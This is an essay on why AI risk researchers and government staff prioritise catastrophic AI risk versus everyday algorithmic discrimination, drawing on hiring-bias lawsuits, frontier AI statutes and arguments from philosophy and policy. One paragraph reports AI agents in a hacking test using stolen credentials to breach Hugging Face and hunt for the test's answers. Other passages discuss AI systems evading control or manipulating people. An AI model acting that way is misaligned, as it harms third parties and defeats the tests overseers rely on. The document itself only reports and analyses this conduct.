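# Catastrophic AI Risk and Everyday Algorithmic Harm: Why Risk Experts and Government Staff Set Different Priorities

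## Two kinds of AI harm and the people who work on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already screen job applicants, help decide who receives benefits and match faces for the police, and their mistakes harm individuals. More capable systems might also contribute to disasters that kill many people at once. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have mostly worried about such disasters, while the officials who write and enforce rules for automated systems have mostly worked on discrimination, privacy and jobs.

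Officials' priorities on AI harm depend on the office and the date, so any claim about them should specify both. Until about 2022, it was fair to say that experts feared catastrophe while officials feared bias, but that is now a poor summary. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, federal agencies have pulled back from addressing algorithmic discrimination, and the White House, Congress and several states have taken up the dangers of the most advanced models.

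### A rejected applicant and a mass-casualty event

A woman applied to work as an online tutor for iTutorGroup, which sold English lessons to students in China, and was immediately rejected. About a day later she submitted the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported this from a complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law. According to the EEOC (2023), the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and agreed to pay $365,000.

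Everyday algorithmic harm is harm that automated systems already do to identifiable people, such as a biased hiring score, a wrongful benefit denial or a false face match. The systems can be simple. News reports treated the iTutorGroup lawsuit as an AI case, but the law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the EEOC's lawyers never mentioned AI or machine learning in their complaint. They described a form that collected birth dates and a rule that acted on them.

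Algorithmic discrimination is the part of everyday algorithmic harm that anti-discrimination law covers. It is unlawful unequal treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful unequal effect on one, through an automated system. iTutorGroup's alleged rule was a clear case of unequal treatment because it explicitly used age and sex. Most disputes over modern software are harder because nobody has written such a rule. Lawyers then turn to disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it burdens a protected group without adequate justification.

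The leading American example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a company whose recruiting software screens applicants for many employers. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, The Spokesman-Review reported in *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools assess only job qualifications. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age-discrimination part of the case, according to Boursorama, a French financial news site.

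In the mass-casualty scenario, which has not yet happened, someone gets expert-level help from a frontier model in making a pathogen, releases it, and kills or badly injures more than 50 people. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators often define them by the amount of computation used to train them, and California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

California's legislature wrote this kind of event into a statute, SB 53, in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

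- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use virtually the same definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Outside the statutes, the term refers more loosely to the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage to society through misuse, accident or loss of control, with no set minimum number of deaths.

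Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Two people who both say they worry about catastrophic AI risk may have very different harms in mind, anywhere from 51 casualties to extinction. A legislator, for instance, can vote for the 50-person threshold without believing that AI could ever take over the world.

As of November 2026, leading AI companies had disclosed no incidents that caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). There is, however, evidence of precursors. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes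 and Emerging Risks*, which AAP carried. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases of people using its models in ways that could support such work, as Capital FM reported in *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).

Loss of control also has a precursor. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and looked there for the test's answers. A United Nations scientific panel later defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel added that the breach being stopped eventually did not guarantee reliable control, as the Hindustan Times reported in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models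 are currently trained*.

Some events fit neither category well. According to the Canadian authorities, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in February 2026, then went to a school and killed five students and a teacher. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Survivors and victims' families have sued, alleging that the company overrode its own safety team's advice to alert the police. OpenAI disputes the allegations about how it decided not to, as NPR reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The casualties fall below California's threshold, and the statute's list of conduct doesn't include a killer's conversations with a chatbot about guns. But a school shooting doesn't belong with everyday harms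 such as a biased hiring score either.

### Who the experts and the officials are

AI risk experts are researchers and advocates whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Most belong to the AI safety research community, which studies the behaviour and dangers of advanced models. A related community, AI ethics, focuses on fairness, accountability and present social harm. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) attributes the difference mostly to emphasis and identifies existential risk as the distinguishing concern of AI safety. Outsiders often miss the distinction. Häggström recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing.

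"AI expert" is a wider label. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, more than 100 AI experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers deepfake fraud and apps that generate fake nude images as well as biological weapons. A survey of "AI experts" may therefore include many people who spend little time on catastrophic risk.

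Dario Amodei shares the experts' worry, but he also runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI models. He has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, as the Associated Press recalled in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Government staff do jobs that differ a good deal from one another. (Elected politicians are a separate group: they hire some of these people and set the terms for the rest.)

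A legislative aide works for one member of a legislature, reads and drafts bills, and briefs the member before votes, usually on several subjects besides technology. Committee staff work for a committee's leaders, organising hearings and preparing bills on subjects within the committee's jurisdiction. In November 2026, some incoming leaders of House committees lobbied against a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

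Civil rights enforcers investigate complaints and sue if necessary. Much of their work concerns people who have already been harmed. In the iTutorGroup case, for example, the EEOC tried to settle through its conciliation process, sued when that failed, and obtained a decree that lets it monitor the company for at least five years.

Consumer regulators police how businesses treat the public. The Federal Trade Commission does this nationally. State attorneys general do it within their states, and they sometimes write the rules they enforce. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules on automated tools that influence consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's job, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or a similar essential matter. The rules would apply to the developers who build these tools and the deployers who use them on people.

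An evaluator at a government safety institute starts with a model, often before the public has used it, and can begin work before anyone has been hurt. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under voluntary agreements with the major developers, it tests models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An EEOC lawyer and a CAISI evaluator are both federal officials working on AI, but they could spend their whole careers working on different problems.

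### Three periods

Until about 2022, AI risk experts and government staff had separate agendas. The EEOC launched an initiative on AI and hiring in 2021 and sued iTutorGroup the next year, in what Claims Journal (2023) described as the agency's first case over a company's use of AI in employment decisions. Risk experts, meanwhile, were arguing about AI systems that did not exist yet. According to Häggström, the most respected forecast of the time was from 2020 and put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. Given that forecast, an agency that already had complainants had little reason to turn its attention elsewhere.

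Governments took up both kinds of harm in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that covered both dangerous capabilities in the largest models and discrimination in areas such as housing and hiring. A few days later, Britain held an international summit on frontier AI, and it also set up the first government AI safety institute. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination.

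The United States reversed course in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against the use of disparate impact theory. According to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the EEOC can no longer use the theory as a result. Private plaintiffs, such as those suing Workday, still can. Trump later ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

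Policy on frontier models moved the other way. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities. It also created a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their developers share them with other trusted partners. Around the same time, the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two new models and OpenAI to limit a preview to trusted partners, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Illinois joined California and New York in July with its own frontier safety law, and members of both parties introduced frontier bills in Congress the same month.

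Officials' concern has only partly shifted from one kind of harm to the other. The June order is mainly about cybersecurity and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Trump has so far rejected warnings that advanced AI threatens humanity. Several states still regulate consequential decisions, and the National Law Review cites Connecticut's new law on automated employment tools and Colorado's revised law as examples. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 to press for bills on frontier safety and on civil rights.

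### Five candidate explanations

People who have written about the gap offer five kinds of explanation for why the two groups set different priorities and why those priorities have moved: beliefs about the future, legal mandates, the kind of evidence available, money and careers, and party politics.

Beliefs about AI risk are the most obvious candidate for explaining why priorities differ. Thorburn and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* that the main difference between the two research communities is arguably how likely they think out-of-control AI is, and that quarrels over urgency and funding follow from it. If the same holds for officials, those who come to share the experts' forecast should change what they work on, and surveys should show that beliefs predict priorities.

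An agency's mandate would determine its staff's priorities whatever they personally believe. An EEOC lawyer who worries about engineered pandemics still has no power to sue anyone over them. If this explanation is right, a government that wants its staff to work on catastrophic risk has to create posts for that purpose, as some governments did with the AI safety institutes.

The two harms produce very different kinds of evidence. The EEOC could point to two applications that differed only in the date of birth, and to more than 200 people with a claim to compensation. For biological weapons, officials have had company tests that failed to rule out the danger. If this difference in evidence is what held them back, a vivid incident should move them to act. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an advanced system. Its sponsors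 introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The timing suggests that the breach prompted the bill, but it cannot show that the sponsors would have held back otherwise.

The accusations get personal over money and careers. Thorburn and colleagues report a complaint from people in AI ethics that their rivals have had more funding, recruited better on campuses and placed sympathetic people in influential positions. Some in AI safety dispute that this imbalance exists. Thorburn and colleagues also say that talk of existential risk can help technology companies hire staff, attract investment and shape regulation in their favour. Grant and career records can settle part of this, but they are much weaker evidence of motive, since a foundation may fund people because it already agrees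 with them.

Party politics is the strongest explanation for the recent changes. The EEOC enforces the same civil rights statutes as it did in 2021, but it reversed its position on disparate impact after a change of president. Neither mandates nor beliefs about future AI easily explain that reversal. Party explains less about frontier models. A Democrat and a Republican sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, and a different bipartisan pair sponsors the FRONTIER Act, the other main House bill on the subject. Party may therefore explain the federal retreat from addressing bias much better than the new interest in catastrophe.

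## The arguments for putting one kind of harm first

Fully explaining why experts and officials chose different priorities would not settle who chose better. People who put catastrophe first argue mainly from how much humanity could lose, while those who put present harm first argue from the harm automated systems already cause and who suffers it. Officials make a separate argument based on what a public office is allowed to do and what results it can demonstrate.

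### The case for catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rates a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them and how likely it is. Among equally likely risks, existential risks rate worst. To show how much worse, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent every later generation from existing. He expected most people to hold the opposite view.

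Bostrom estimates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives of normal length could still lie ahead. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then have an expected value at least a hundred times that of saving a million lives.

A separate argument for putting catastrophic risk first is that some catastrophes are irreversible. After an accident, regulators usually see what went wrong, limit the damage and tighten the rules. They can't do that after an accident that nobody survives, so the precautions have to be right the first time. A disaster that killed 100 million people would leave survivors who could write better rules, but few people would accept learning that way.

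Advocates of this view also expect ordinary politics to neglect such risks. Safety from extinction is a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, and most of the beneficiaries are not yet born. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre on such risks, added that risks that look negligible in any one year add up over time. Bostrom gives an example from an influential British review of climate economics, which assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, or about 9.5% over a century.

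A government that took Bostrom's calculation literally would have to impose almost any sacrifice on living people for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think no democracy could keep up such a policy. They base their argument instead on cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use in areas such as road safety.

Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They put the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people at about 1.85% per decade, relying mostly on published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. They suppose that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion would lower this risk by 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount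 the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, including about $517 billion for Americans already alive.

This is a much better argument to bring to an official than Bostrom's, but AI is a small part of it. Shulman and Thornley allot AI at most $10 billion and call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. On their cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. The required reduction is very small, but nobody could measure whether a programme had achieved it.

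Putting AI on the list requires further premises. Häggström gives three for loss of control: that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power, that they could do so fairly soon, and that such machines may pursue goals harmful to humans unless someone makes sure they don't. The case for misuse needs none of these premises, because someone who wants to release a pathogen already has the goal and a model only has to supply the missing expertise.

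### The case for present harm

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) posted a reply from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way. They pointed to workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken without consent, and immigrants facing automated border controls. They also wanted to keep responsibility with the companies, arguing that talk of powerful digital minds makes the machine seem responsible when people decided to build and deploy it.

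The case rests partly on the fact that these victims exist and partly on justice. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this worry "deferred justice," meaning that equality has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. Some critics go further. One, whose remark appears in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, suggests that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them until it has hurt everyone else.

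That last remark is about motives and has no bearing on whether the risk is real. The argument from justice is stronger because it is an objection to adding up harms at all. If biased systems keep harming the same disadvantaged group, a count of cases understates the wrong. The obvious reply is that an engineered pandemic would kill disadvantaged people too, probably more of them than of the rich. But a state that tolerates discrimination today is failing people it has already promised to protect, and that obligation doesn't depend on any forecast.

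The case also rests on doubt that AI would cause human extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, write that one species can wipe out another by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment. They argue that none of these fits AI. AI systems depend on people for power, chips and cables, and an AI could do without people only once machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would give humans a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

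Häggström thinks this kind of reasoning overlooks an AI's ability to deceive and manipulate people into acting for it. Richards and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the best defence is to work on the manipulation and scams that exist now. That is sensible, but their checkpoints help only if someone is watching and has the power to stop what they see.

Richards and colleagues also compare the catastrophe argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes any probability above zero decisive. The comparison somewhat weakens Bostrom's calculation, because its stakes are finite but large enough to have much the same effect. It doesn't weaken the case made by Shulman and Thornley, who count ordinary deaths at the usual monetary value. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could kill millions of people, and that a flawed system in a nuclear arsenal might do so, but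 they object to making rogue superintelligence a global priority. Someone could agree with all of this and still vote for California's 50-person threshold.

Finally, people can check whether remedies for present harm work. If an agency orders reviews of automated benefit denials, it can count how many the reviewers overturn. A rule against engineered pandemics is harder to evaluate because, most of the time, no such pandemic would occur even if the rule were useless.

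### What an official needs before acting

Kamala Harris, then vice president and an elected politician rather than a member of staff, declined to put either kind of harm first. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered in London the day before she joined Britain's AI summit, she called AI-made bioweapons a profound threat. She then described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She said a definition of AI safety should cover the full spectrum of risk.

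Philosophically, this makes the word "existential" too broad to distinguish one kind of harm from another. Her other point matters more to agency staff. She argued that laws on privacy, transparency and consumer protection already applied to AI companies, and that the government could enforce them.

An agency may use only the powers a legislature has given it. It also needs a record of harm that will stand up in court or in a rule-making, and a remedy it can order and supervise. The iTutorGroup case had all three: an age discrimination statute, rejected applicants, and a settlement that combined money with monitoring. A pandemic that hasn't happened has no victims to compensate. An official may therefore work on discrimination first without having a view on which harm is worse.

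Politicians also demand a record of harm when they consider new laws. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on severe harms from advanced models, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science." Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the demand more carefully. Following an international scientific review, it places bias, scams and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence, and calls the evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control unclear but growing. It also recommends that policymakers ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. But it warns that rules based on thin evidence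 may be useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think demanding evidence can itself cause harm. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded, which made it easier to neglect the warnings. The available evidence is also skewed toward what is easy to measure. Researchers find openly racist output from a language model more easily than subtle bias in how the model describes people, so a strict standard of evidence can lead officials to neglect everyday harm as well. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a Stanford-affiliated adviser, who said that there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination either.

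They propose requiring less proof when a rule mainly produces information. They would require strong evidence for a ban on a model, but much less for a duty to document tests and report incidents, because the purpose of that duty is to find out whether stronger action is justified. The California report makes similar recommendations. This approach answers the official's objection reasonably well if the legislature grants the authority. It is less helpful to someone who thinks the first incident could be so severe that there would be no later chance to act.

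### One million deaths and one million denials

An invented example shows how these arguments compare in numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI leads to an event that kills 100 million people in the next 20 years, which is 1 million expected deaths. Suppose also that automated systems wrongly deny benefits or medical care to 50,000 people a year, which is 1 million cases over the same 20 years.

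The totals are equal, but a denial is rarely as bad as a death. Some people who are denied lose a few weeks' income, and others lose a cancer treatment. If 100 denials are on average as bad as one death, the million denials are as bad as 10,000 deaths, and the catastrophe is a hundred times worse.

However, an office has to choose between rules, and a rule's benefit depends on both the size of the problem and how much of it the rule prevents. If a testing rule for frontier developers cuts the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, it prevents 10,000 expected deaths. If a rule requiring a person to review every automated denial prevents 60% of the wrongful ones, it prevents 600,000 cases, which weigh as much as 6,000 deaths. The catastrophic risk is a hundred times larger than the harm from wrongful denials, but the benefit of the testing rule is less than twice that of the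 review rule, and modest changes to the assumptions reverse the order.

| Change to the invented figures | Testing rule: expected deaths prevented | Review rule: equivalent deaths prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| The chance of catastrophe is 0.5% | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 20 denials are as bad as one death | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The testing rule removes a tenth of the risk | 100,000 | 6,000 |
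| The office has no power over AI developers | 0 | 6,000 |

Some of these inputs are easier to check than others. Auditors could check the 60% figure within a year or two by sampling case files. Twenty years without a catastrophe would barely help anyone tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk, and experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than a factor of two. The estimate of how much the testing rule would reduce the risk is even less certain. Someone who distrusts both figures has a good reason to prefer the review rule, but the true risk could also be 5%, which would strengthen the case for the testing rule.

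The bottom row of the table matters most to staff. A benefits agency can order reviews of its own decisions but can't order a developer to test a model. For an office that evaluates frontier models and has no authority over benefits, the zero would be in the other column.

The table leaves out two of the earlier arguments. One hundred million people are little more than 1% of humanity, so the hypothetical event isn't existential. If it had even a small chance of leading to extinction, and future generations were counted as Bostrom counts them, the testing rule would come out ahead in every row except the last. The argument from justice weighs against the testing rule. Someone who holds it would refuse to average the denials if most of them fell on the same minority, and might refuse to trade them against deaths at any exchange rate.

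### Are the two harms one problem?

Some writers reject the choice between the two harms because they think both have the same causes. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* lists competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that concern both research communities. *Mind the Gap!* links ethics researchers' interest in transparency to safety researchers' interest in interpretability, because both groups are trying to find out why a model does what it does. Both also want people to be able to supervise complex systems reliably. There is some agreement on policy too, since DAIR attacked the pause letter but supported its call for watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media.

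Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared AI ethics and AI safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend joint work on those problems, but note that merging the two communities or their worldviews might be neither feasible nor desirable. Despite these shared concerns, ethics researchers dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities.

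Harms with a shared cause can still need separate remedies. Weak accountability may explain both a biased hiring tool and a carelessly released frontier model, but comparing selection rates by race won't show whether a model can help make a pathogen. Opacity isn't always the cause, either. iTutorGroup's alleged rule simply checked applicants' dates of birth, so advances in interpretability wouldn't have helped them.

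A more ambitious version of the view holds that everyday harms can add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time until a shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure devices have worn down public trust and the economy when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

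Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. Although the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, it does little to show that societies can't recover from them. The scenario also relies heavily on a cyberattack that would be a catastrophe by itself, while discrimination is only one part of the background. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. So the argument gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about mass manipulation and economic instability, but much less reason to care about the woman whom iTutorGroup rejected.

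Accumulative harm is also hard for officials to investigate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that such harm can build up through repeated use without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. An investigator would then have no incident to start from and no obvious company to charge.

### Policies that help one agenda and hurt the other

The conflict is most direct over open models. Anyone can download them, and nobody can recall a copy afterwards, which is a strong reason to restrict them if the fear is misuse or loss of control. Richards and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that limits on releasing models and training data could hamper efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Outside researchers would lose access to models they want to test for bias, and small companies would have fewer alternatives to the largest suppliers.

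The same tension affects how many developers a government should want, since a few companies are easier to inspect than thousands. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and strict rules for development. Large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small ones, so the controls may entrench them. DAIR counts the concentration of power as one of the harms already under way. Kasirzadeh would combine central oversight of advanced AI with a network of bodies that watch particular sectors, which is a sensible way to divide supervision but wouldn't increase the number of competitors.

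Disclosure and privacy raise similar problems. DAIR wants companies to publish their training data and model designs, while Bostrom lists restrictions on hazardous information among the measures that might keep humanity safe. A developer could show the details only to a regulator, in confidence, which might satisfy a safety inspector but would leave the public unable to hold the company to account. Bostrom also suggests that some future dangers might require states to monitor every significant group or individual. In the same article, he warns that speculative fears could serve as an excuse for oppressive security agencies, a warning privacy regulators would endorse.

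The two priorities conflict most sharply over money, but only under the most demanding version of the argument for putting catastrophe first. Shulman and Thornley write that a government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations would raise taxes and cut programmes that hardly affect extinction risk, including Social Security and many kinds of medical care. These are the kinds of benefits that faulty algorithms wrongly deny to people. Shulman and Thornley reject that policy and expect their preferred approach, based on cost-benefit analysis, to place no heavy burden on people alive today.

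## How anti-discrimination law reaches algorithms

In the United States, officials' power to act on a biased algorithm comes mostly from laws older than the software, mainly civil rights statutes that Congress passed between 1964 and 1990. These statutes apply to decisions about jobs, homes and loans, whether a manager or a program makes them. But they work mainly when somebody complains and then proves a case, and both are harder when software made the decision.

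### From a complaint to a remedy

Three federal statutes cover most hiring cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people. A rejected applicant must normally file a charge with the EEOC before suing under any of them. The deadline for filing is usually 180 days, or 300 days in a state that has its own enforcement agency.

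The EEOC notifies the employer and investigates, and it can subpoena records. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer discriminated, it must try conciliation before it can sue. It sues in only a small fraction of cases. More often the applicant gets a notice of her right to sue and has to find her own lawyer. An EEOC commissioner can also open a case without a complainant, which is useful with software because rejected applicants seldom know what screened them out.

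A plaintiff can try to prove disparate treatment, the legal term for open unequal treatment of the kind alleged against iTutorGroup. Most cases over modern software depend on disparate impact instead.

That theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. A power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with doing the work. The Court held that this was unlawful even without any intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, in three steps:

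1. The applicant identifies a practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

A hiring tool might mark applicants down for gaps in their employment. Women and people who have been seriously ill tend to have more gaps. A woman challenging the tool would have to show that it recommends fewer women for interview. The employer could answer that gaps predict poor performance, and she could reply that the tool picks equally good staff without that input. She has almost none of the data she needs for this, because the employer has the records of who applied and the vendor has the model.

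Age cases are even harder to win, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is an easier test than business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate impact claims over age.

If the applicant wins, a court can order the employer to hire her, pay lost wages and change the practice. Title VII allows compensation for distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and caps them at $300,000 per person even for the largest employers. So a single disparate-impact case is rarely worth much to a lawyer unless many applicants sue together.

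Housing and credit law work the same way, through different agencies. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 lets a rejected tenant complain to the Department of Housing and Urban Development or sue directly, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the act covers disparate impact. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, settled a suit for about $2.3 million without admitting liability. The plaintiffs alleged that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers.

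The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that refuses a loan to tell the applicant the specific reasons, or how to get them, normally within 30 days. The employment statutes have no such requirement. State officials can bring credit cases too. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its automated underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. One input to the underwriting was the average default rate at an applicant's college.

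### A suit against the vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether these statutes also cover the company that makes the software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 after about a hundred rejections from employers that used its software. He sued the vendor because it was what the employers had in common. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer for the purposes of the case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She reasoned that employers might have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent.

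On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of an expanded complaint against Workday go ahead, as reported in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She kept a disability claim about "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps and dismissed, on procedural grounds, a claim about Asian American applicants. She also let people outside California sue under the state's anti-discrimination law. Workday had argued that California had too little connection to their applications. According to lawyers at Duane Morris, Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. If that ruling survives, a vendor based in California could be subject to California law when it screens applicants for a job in Texas.

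The parties now dispute whether the applicants can continue to sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a collective action on age. It was open to people who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were 40 or older when they applied, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The plaintiffs have since also asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

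On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, and each decides whether to switch on the three features at issue and how to configure them. Workday says there is no evidence that those features scored most of the people who joined. It compared applicants' statements about 112 employers that had enabled a feature with statements about nearly 500 that hadn't, and found that both sets described the same outcomes, either rejection or no reply.

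This argument is serious because a rejection alone doesn't show that software caused it. But it compares what applicants reported and doesn't measure rejection rates. The data the two sides exchanged don't include ages, and the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. Workday says it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but an outsider can't check this for older applicants without knowing applicants' ages.

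Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, though few probably would. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, more than three years after Mobley filed his complaint.

### The federal retreat

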